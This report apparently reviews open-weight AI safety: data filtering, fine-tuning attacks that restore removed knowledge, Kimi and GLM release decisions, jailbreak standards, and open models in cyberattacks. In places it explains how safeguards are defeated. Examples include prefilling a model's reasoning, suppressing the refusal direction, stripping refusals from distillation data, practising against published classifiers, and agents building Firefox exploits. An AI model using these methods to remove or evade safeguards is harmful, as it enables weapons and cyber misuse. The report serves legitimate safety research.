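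Their filter has two stages. A keyword search first checks every document against a list of terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then identifies which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

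For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On weapons-related biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the other options.

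The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences had lasted. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so a company that adapts such a model for its own work is unlikely to weaken the protection by accident.

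Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost $136 if each processor rents for $4 an hour, so resisting one is weaker protection than the number of steps suggests. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, and they expect good training text to be harder to obtain. The collection they used, together with its test questions and companion sets, cost its creators over $200,000. The text is easier to obtain when the knowledge is already in published papers, since an attacker only has to find and collect them.

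The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false information. They had Claude rewrite the documents with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed them into the final phase of training. But this often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Supplying what the filter removed

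A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. This seriously limits the protection that filtering gives when a model can search the web.

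Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker is missing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give the model the right paper could also read it, so the model may add little. That argument is convincing if the attacker needs a single fact, but less so if they need to find dozens of papers, notice where the papers disagree and turn them into a plan, which is the kind of work people increasingly give to AI agents.

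Filtering might still help with such a project. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of models. A model that knows nothing about a subject may not know what to search for or which result to trust. The researchers knew of no direct test of this on large models.

### Finer filters and active suppression

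Removing whole documents also discards useful text, because an article on cell biology may contain only two sentences that a developer wants to keep out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In the stronger version of their method, a placeholder replaces each unwanted token and the model never learns to predict it.

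The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much about real dangers. They treated biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. The largest token-filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

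The 7,000-fold figure measures how well the filter kept medical knowledge out, but it is little guide to how hard that knowledge is to put back. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. Their token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which is evidence against the worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions on a subject it doesn't understand.

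In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens that took:

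| Protection | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

With suppression, the attack took three times as long as with document filtering alone in the smallest model and 20 times as long in the largest. Unlearning after training added little at either size. Suppression hurt performance mainly in biology, where the largest model did somewhat worse than with filtering alone. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

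The trend with size is promising, but two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning a model of that size on so few tokens should take a few minutes at most. Kimi K3 has more than 2,500 times as many parameters, so extending the trend that far would be unwise.

The results for document filtering seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood an attack of 305 million tokens instead of 100,000. The two teams set the attacker different goals. Glarou and Jaggi counted an attack as successful once the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model could. Some of that ability is probably familiarity with how such papers are written, which a model can learn quickly. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of specific facts. Its models were also trained on about four times as much text per parameter, which probably made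 the unfiltered model harder to match. A count of tokens or steps is therefore meaningless without knowing what the attacker had to achieve.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot noticed that its model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

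The company measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
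| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from Kimi K3 to its successor. The removal took away 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The other five sixths came from training that Moonshot kept, or from security material that it failed to find. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that solves four out of five such tasks is still very capable.

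Hacking is hard to filter out of training data because most of the skill is ordinary programming. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program uses memory, test an idea and find out why it failed. Removing everything that teaches those abilities would also ruin the model as a coding assistant, which is what most of Moonshot's customers want. By contrast, a model can't work out the result of a particular virus experiment by reasoning alone, so it probably won't know the result if the papers reporting it are missing from the training data.

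O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with a harmful request. Hacking fits neither category. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues named it as an open question for filtering, and Moonshot's result, the first evidence on that question, is discouraging.

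Moonshot's result isn't conclusive, because the company started late. According to the Kimi launch post, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. A developer who filtered from the beginning might remove more. Moonshot's figures also come from its own test, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the unreleased version.

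The evidence on biology is also more mixed than the contrast suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and Casper and colleagues add that it has not produced lasting protection on some niche scientific topics. One possible reason is that a good model can infer a small piece of missing knowledge from the related material it has learned. A developer may therefore have to remove much more biology than the dangerous part, which would make the model less useful to researchers and doctors.

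How well filtering works also depends on the model's size and how carefully the filtering is done. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, even though it targeted the kind of knowledge that filtering is supposed to work for. They found it hard to say why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to find it. The careful experiments that succeeded all used far smaller models.

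Moonshot's stated aim was modest. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The removal did make a difference by a related standard, which is how K3.1 Pro compares with DeepSeek's rival open model. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model but would have scored higher without the removal. The availability of DeepSeek's model also limits what the removal can achieve, since anyone who switches to it regains half of the 9.5 points that K3.1 Pro lost.

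### How to test whether protection lasts

Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A useful test therefore has to measure how much an attack requires. The same attack can seem much easier or harder depending on whether it is measured in steps, tokens, computing power or human effort, as the $136 attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models shows. A tester should report several of these measures and how hard the training text was to obtain.

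Testers also need to search for the fine-tuning settings that work best against each model, because small changes to the speed of fine-tuning or the choice of examples can decide whether a defence holds. Glarou and Jaggi did this for the speed and schedule of their fine-tuning. Attackers can also delete some of the weights, store the weights less precisely, merge the model with another one or interfere with its activations. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant methods against most of these attacks.

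It matters who tests a defence, because its inventors know which attacks they designed it for. Tamper-resistant training looked much weaker once other people attacked it. Testers should also check the model's general ability before and after the developer adds the protection, since a defence that damages the whole model may look durable only because the model can no longer do anything well.

If a model's protection depends on it lacking certain information, tests have to supply that information through a prompt or a search tool, both before and after fine-tuning. They should also use realistic tasks, because multiple-choice questions can reward guessing. O'Brien's team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their original question set, where chance is 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

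*Deep Ignorance* meets more of these conditions than the other studies described here. The team fine-tuned the models on both harmful and harmless text, interfered with their activations, supplied missing information and published the models for others to attack. It falls short mainly on size and realism. Its models were far weaker than current ones, and larger models often learn more from each example, so even a few documents that slip through a filter might be enough to teach them what it was meant to remove. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering.

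Testing a model with trillions of parameters in the same way would require a developer to train it twice, with and without the filter. Moonshot avoided pretraining twice by comparing two versions of the later training on top of one pretrained model. The missing step is to fine-tune the released version on exploit tasks and report how much training it takes to get from 81.0% back to 90.5%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, according to Raschka, so anyone with enough hardware can now try this.

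## Do safety methods spread as fast as capabilities?

Safety methods usually spread more slowly than capabilities. Safety training has taken roughly 7 to 11 months to get from a closed model to the first open-weight release that used it, while capabilities currently lag by about four months. Filters around the model have taken longer, and they can't stop someone who runs the weights privately. These delays are only for the first developer to adopt each method, and others, including some closed developers, have followed years later or not at all.

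### Dating four methods

Developers rarely announce when they first use a safety method, so these dates are the earliest clear public ones.

Refusal training reached the public with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. Meta released Llama 2, whose chat versions had similar training, 230 days later. ChatGPT is a better starting point than InstructGPT, OpenAI's model from January 2022, because InstructGPT still followed most harmful instructions. OpenAI was already training models on human ratings by then, and counting from that month would more than double the delay.

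Training a model to reason about a safety policy came later. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. The company writes rules for handling risky requests, has a model produce answers whose reasoning refers to those rules, and keeps the best answers. It then trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall the rules. OpenAI used this method for its o1 series, which began with o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The first major open-weight release with the same training was OpenAI's gpt-oss, 327 days later.

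OpenAI gave its customers a free classifier for harmful text in August 2022, and had offered a simpler filter before that. In December 2023, Meta published Llama Guard, an open-weight model that checks both requests and answers.

When dangerous-capability testing spread to open-weight models depends on how thorough a test has to be to count. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers checked whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. Four months later, Meta reported in a few sentences that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help people make weapons. Meta's first full study came with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, when it compared teams planning a chemical or biological attack with and without the model.

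| Method | Closed model or service | Open-weight release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 7.5 months |
| Reasoning about a safety policy | o1-preview, September 2024 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | 11 months |
| Classifiers | OpenAI's moderation service, August 2022 | Llama Guard, December 2023 | 16 months |
| Dangerous-capability testing, brief | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 4 months |
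| Dangerous-capability testing, full | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months |

Recent capability lags are mostly shorter. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, and CAISI found it similar overall to a model about six months older. But each method's lag should be compared with the capability lag from the same period. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, so refusal training and basic testing spread faster than capability did in 2023.

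With reasoning models, by contrast, the capability spread faster than the safety method. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview's score 130 days after that model's release, while the method OpenAI had used to make o1-preview's reasoning safer took 327 days to appear in a major open-weight model. That open-weight model was OpenAI's own, so the method took at least that long to reach a competitor's. Copying seems to have sped up more for capabilities than for safeguards, but four methods are too few to establish a trend.

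### Which methods travel with the weights

Refusal training and policy reasoning change the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them, and ordinary users benefit without doing anything. A hostile user can remove them, but may not need to. Timm and colleagues point out that someone running an open-weight model can interfere with how it produces its answer, for example by writing the first lines of its reasoning so that it starts with a decision to help.

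A related method, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to prioritize the instructions of the company running a service over those of its users. Timm and colleagues recommend strengthening it. The training stays in the weights when someone downloads the model, but it protects nobody on a private copy, because the same person writes both sets of instructions.

Classifiers, monitoring and identity checks need someone to run them. A developer can publish a classifier with a model, but the model works just as well without it.

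Dangerous-capability testing is useful because the results can lead a developer to remove dangerous material from the training data or withhold the weights. Those decisions affect hostile users too. The testing itself adds no safeguard to the weights, so if the results don't change the release, it mainly informs the public.

### What an open classifier can and can't do

In July 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web.

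This solves a problem for honest companies. Suppose a school runs a tutoring service on an open-weight model. It can write a rule against instructions for making weapons and have the classifier check each question before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the pupil. The school doesn't need to collect thousands of dangerous examples or train its own filter, and it can change the rules without retraining anything. Because the classifier is small, checking every message needn't cost much.

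Like any filter, this has no effect on someone who runs the same model without it, and a pupil who wants a blocked answer can look for a host that doesn't use it.

Publishing a classifier also gives attackers a copy to practise on. They can test thousands of disguised requests on their own computers, with no risk of a ban, and send only those that get through to a service that uses the classifier. Researchers can use the same access to find and report weaknesses. For a small company that would otherwise have no filter, a published classifier is still clearly better than none.

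### What two weeks of testing changed in GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from later training. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected.

Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these three protections, only the training could be released with the weights. Z.ai also planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users and to share early access with selected partners. According to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026), the extra hardening was meant to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence.

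Z.ai delayed the weights but not all access to the model. 杨 reports that all subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use GLM-5.3 from the first day. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists that plan at $18 to $168 a month. During the two weeks, the public had a version behind Z.ai's filters, while the company and its partners tested what would happen without them.

Z.ai first released the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3-Flash. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that they were already available. The main model followed on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch.

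The clearest change was in the licence. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash came with the permissive MIT licence. GLM-5.3 has its own, which allows commercial use and fine-tuning but requires a security review of some large hosts, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The requirement applies only to organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. It could push the largest cloud companies to add filters, but smaller hosts are exempt and a criminal group would ignore it.

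A change in the model itself is much harder to find. The model card gives results on 16 benchmarks, three of them hacking tests, but nothing about refusals, jailbreaks or the findings of the two-week assessment. The ExploitBench score it lists is 54.4%, the same figure Z.ai gave at launch, so the card doesn't show whether the hardening had any effect.

Outside tests suggest that it had little effect on hacking ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute later measured about 52% on ExploitBench after correcting its set-up, and CAISI's result was slightly higher than Z.ai's own. These scores should have been clearly lower if Z.ai had removed much of the model's skill at exploits after the launch. The trusted-access programme lost most of its purpose on 28 August, when anyone could download a model with much the same skill.

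The two weeks may have improved refusals instead. But nobody outside Z.ai has published a comparison of refusals before and after, and in September Fasano and colleagues got past the released model's safeguards in most of their simulated attacks. Z.ai could settle the question by running the same malicious requests and exploit tasks on both versions. Moonshot published a similar comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro two months later, covering only exploit tasks.

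Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for releasing weights late. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits. Z.ai adopted the closed developers' practice of testing with partners first, but it can't keep restricting access after releasing the weights, as closed developers normally do. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or modified the weights.

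Any later correction would also have to reach many people. The model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which people make so a model can run on cheaper hardware.

### Who publishes frameworks and test results

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published one by 2025. Some of them, including Meta, release open weights. Meta published its framework in February 2025, about 17 months after the first.

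Z.ai, then known abroad as Zhipu, was one of the original sixteen. More than two years after Z.ai made its promise, The Next Web reported that the company had published no framework for GLM-5.2. The two-week delay for GLM-5.3 shows that Z.ai assesses its models for danger, but without a framework, outsiders can't tell what result would have made the company wait longer or withhold the weights.

Chinese developers have had a local example to follow since July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that should stop a release. The laboratory, which also publishes open-weight models, then tested models from several companies against these lines. It found none past a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.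 The framework is available in Chinese and English, but its publication doesn't oblige any company to use it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 almost a year after the framework was published.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies in its AI Safety Index:

| Company | Grade | Leading models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | closed |
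| OpenAI | C+ | closed |
| Google DeepMind | C | closed |
| xAI | D | closed |
| Z.ai | D | open-weight |
| Meta | D | open-weight |
| DeepSeek | D | open-weight |
| Alibaba | D− | both |

Developers of closed models got the three best grades, but xAI did no better than Z.ai or DeepSeek. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests its models but doesn't disclose it will get a low grade. The index is therefore a reasonable measure of published practice but a weaker measure of model safety.

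Reporting on individual models is even less consistent. OpenAI published what gpt-oss could do after it was trained for harm, DeepSeek added safety results for R1 months after its release, and Moonshot published the effect of removing hacking material. The GLM-5.3 model card contains no results of these kinds. A company choosing an open-weight model therefore has detailed safety information about some and very little about others of similar ability.

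### Closed developers and the Minimal Standard

If open weights were the main obstacle to spreading safety methods, all closed developers should have adopted the best methods by now. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, first published in July 2026, is a good test of this because it requires only protection that other companies already provide.

The standard covers help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. To meet it, a developer must take reasonable measures so that no known or easily discovered version of a listed jailbreak works reliably. The list consists of the 67 techniques from FAR.AI's tests, most adapted from public sources. One presents the harmful request as a missing chapter that the model has to write for an invented manual. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a developer can't meet the standard by blocking a few famous prompts.

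Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so passing doesn't prove that a model is secure. A model that fails would have benefited from publicly described defences.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every combination FAR.AI tried, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had also held up, so Anthropic and OpenAI maintained this protection across at least two releases.

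According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. Anthropic first used its current type of classifier on a public model in May 2025. Fourteen months later, two of its best-funded closed competitors still lacked comparable protection, although Google in particular was close to the frontier in capability. Good safeguards can therefore take longer to spread between closed developers than hacking ability took to spread from closed models to GLM-5.2.

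FAR.AI has not applied the standard to open-weight models, and a pass would mean less for them. A host could add enough filters to meet the standard, but the result would apply only to that host's service, not to the weights.

### Why safeguards spread more slowly

Developers get more credit for capability than for safety. The GLM-5.3 model card presents the hacking scores alongside the coding scores as improvements, and a customer comparing models will see them at once. Better refusals are harder to demonstrate. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. A developer that spends a year on safeguards can't point to an accepted score, and may lose customers if the model refuses too much.

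Rules influence which safeguards developers build. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic biological or cyber misuse. Chinese companies may therefore know a great deal about filtering and refusal training but apply most of it to political content and social stability.

Cost is a weaker explanation than it used to be. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its new classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, which would hurt a company that competes on price. A redesigned version a year later added about 1%. Attack examples for training have also become cheap, because a developer can generate as many as it needs by automatically combining the techniques in the Minimal Standard. But experts who can judge answers about biology or explosives are still expensive, and a small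 company may not be able to hire them.

Companies also keep the weaknesses of their safeguards secret. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how researchers who find a jailbreak face inconsistent reporting channels and non-disclosure agreements that prevent them from publishing it. The developer decides how serious the problem is, and has a reason to play it down. Looking for jailbreaks can itself break a company's terms of use. As a result, other developers may never hear about an attack that would work on their models.

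Some secrecy is justified, since a published jailbreak helps attackers until every developer has fixed it. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks and gave full transcripts only to the companies concerned. But secrecy can't explain why Grok and Gemini failed, because the defences they lacked were public. Secrecy probably matters more for the details that make a filter work well, such as which examples to train it on and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake.

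Distillation can spread safeguards without extra work, since a model that learns from Claude's answers could learn Claude's refusals too. This happened with early open-weight chat models. Vicuna, from March 2023, learned from about 70,000 conversations that people had had with ChatGPT, and picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals. Two months later, the software developer Eric Hartford deleted the refusals from the training data of a similar model, WizardLM, and trained an "uncensored" version on the rest.

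A company that distils a model for its skills now has little reason to keep the model's refusals. It asks mostly for solutions to coding and reasoning problems, which models rarely refuse, and it throws away answers that don't solve the problem. So although distillation can copy refusals, it usually copies skills much better. It can't copy a separate classifier at all, because when the classifier blocks a request, the company gets only a short error message and learns nothing about how the classifier works.

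Distillation can even weaken refusals that a model already has. DeepSeek trained versions of Meta's Llama on R1's answers to improve their reasoning. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that one of these distilled models was less safe than the Llama model it started from. The likely cause is that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless, and R1's own weaker refusals may have added to the effect.

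### How open models speed up safety research

Defenders of open weights can reply that adoption dates don't show where safety methods come from. Outside researchers can't retrain Claude or look at its internal numbers, so they do much of their work on models they can download.

In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety policies. By April 2025, an academic project called STAR-1 had used 1,000 examples of such reasoning to make R1-style models refuse harmful requests much more often, with only a small loss of reasoning ability. Researchers therefore had a working version on open-weight models within four months, about as quickly as R1 had matched o1-preview. The slow step was getting developers to put the method into their main releases.

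Research on open weights has also explained why refusals are so fragile. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity. Suppressing the pattern stopped the refusals, and adding it made a model refuse harmless requests. Developers can use such findings to build monitors that track a model's internal activity. Others have used this finding to remove refusals from models, which requires access to the weights.

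The Minimal Standard relied on an open model to test closed ones. For each harmful request, FAR.AI needed a marking scheme listing the details that would make an answer dangerous. It had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro write ten answers, kept those that complied and extracted the important details. A closed model with good safeguards would have refused to do this work. FAR.AI then used the schemes to grade replies from four companies' closed models, and found universal jailbreaks for models from two of the companies.

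There is therefore a strong case for open models as a research tool, but it doesn't require every new model to be open. The work on refusals and policy reasoning used models behind the frontier, and older weights remain available for such experiments. Newer weights matter more for questions that depend on scale, such as whether data filtering still works in very large models.

Closed developers may also gain more from this research than open-weight developers. When researchers find an attack on an open-weight model, Anthropic or OpenAI can test their own services against it and change their filters within days, while people who run open weights themselves have to wait for the next release.

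## How much do open weights change for attackers and defenders?

By October 2026, an open-weight model could build a working attack on each new release of Firefox for about $1,000 in computing. Yet open-weight models rarely appear in public reports of real attacks, and British officials say ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks they had seen. Defenders can use the same models, but many organisations fix their systems far more slowly than attackers can now find a way in.

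### Comparing a release with what already exists

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what attackers can already do. For example, an open-weight model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so can Wikipedia.

Their method has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and then describes the defences that exist without them. The assessor next gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. The team examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies may still be right, but they don't show by themselves that open models add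 risk.

The method doesn't always favour release. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for this purpose. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, and several incidents had already caused clear harm.

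The result also depends on whether an assessor compares the open release with no release or with offering the same model as a closed service. In the second case, weak safeguards on the closed service make the open release look less harmful, because attackers could have misused the model anyway.

The low rating for hacking rested on three assumptions the team stated openly: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In 2026, some defenders got the best tools first, but the other two assumptions look much less likely to hold. The 2024 rating therefore doesn't automatically apply to a model like GLM-5.3.

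### When each release is compared only with the last

Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk can add up, and recent hacking scores illustrate this. On ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, GLM-5.2 scored about 24% in June 2026, Kimi K3 32% in July and GLM-5.3 54% in August. Suppose a rule allowed developers to publish a model's weights if it beat the best existing open-weight model by no more than 25 points. Both Kimi K3, with a gain of 8 points, and GLM-5.3, with a gain of 22, would pass, even though open-weight models had gained 30 points in about ten weeks.

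If Moonshot had not released Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 would have failed the same test. The scores come from different testers, so the exact differences between them are uncertain, but the problem doesn't depend on the size of those differences.

The choice of test matters as well. A summary on Tabbit of the scores from GLM-5.3's launch includes these:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
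| ExploitBench (browser exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (attacks built within six hours) | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

GLM-5.3 showed little improvement over its predecessor on CyberGym but completed more than three times as many tasks on ExploitGym, so looking only at CyberGym would understate the gain.

Comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model of June 2026, would show the total increase and therefore how much defences need to improve. But it would exaggerate what one developer could prevent by withholding a model, because attackers can use whatever other companies have released since. Comparing the model with the latest release shows what one company's decision changes.

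### What attackers have been caught using

On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The rise began in September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" with software that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself, most of it originally written for security testing.

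A reseller may be selling access to a closed model, so some of the rise could come from closed developers failing to control who uses their accounts. The NCSC named six of the attack tools but not the models they used. One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October. The rise started soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, but that timing is weak evidence that the release caused it, because the attack tools had also become widely available.

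The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier. On this evidence, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. These attacks can still do a lot of damage, because an agent can take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected service that human attackers might have missed for years.

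Earlier in the year, attackers seemed to rely more on closed models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models required more expertise and computing power. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that users of Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. He added that many of the AI-written exploits and malware seen in real attacks weren't very good. The forum posts show that criminals were interested in the model, but not that they had attacked anyone with it.

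One of the clearest cases of attackers using a named open-weight model is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described in July 2025. It used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write commands, then ran them on the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the attackers weren't running it privately, as open weights would have allowed. A month later, the security company ESET found ransomware built around OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, but the ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

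Attacks that use closed models leave better evidence than attacks that use open-weight models. ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security professionals, describes a Chinese-backed group that used Claude to carry out 80–90% of each operation, with people intervening at only four to six decision points. Anthropic could investigate because the work ran through its service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. The small number of confirmed open-weight cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

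The break-in at Hugging Face shows why claims about which kind of model an attacker used need evidence. In its first account, Hugging Face said it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the attack came from OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

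### A thousand dollars per Firefox release

The best evidence of what an open-weight model makes possible comes from an experiment rather than a real attack. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before most users receive the update. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the correction to learn about the flaw. Exploiting the gap used to take a lot of time and expertise.

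In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. They gave the model only information that was public when each version came out. The exploits could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who visited a prepared web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

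An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay more. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment and running preliminary experiments. Some of that was a research cost, and a criminal group could spread the rest over many attacks. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after roughly another $100,000, though they might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model.

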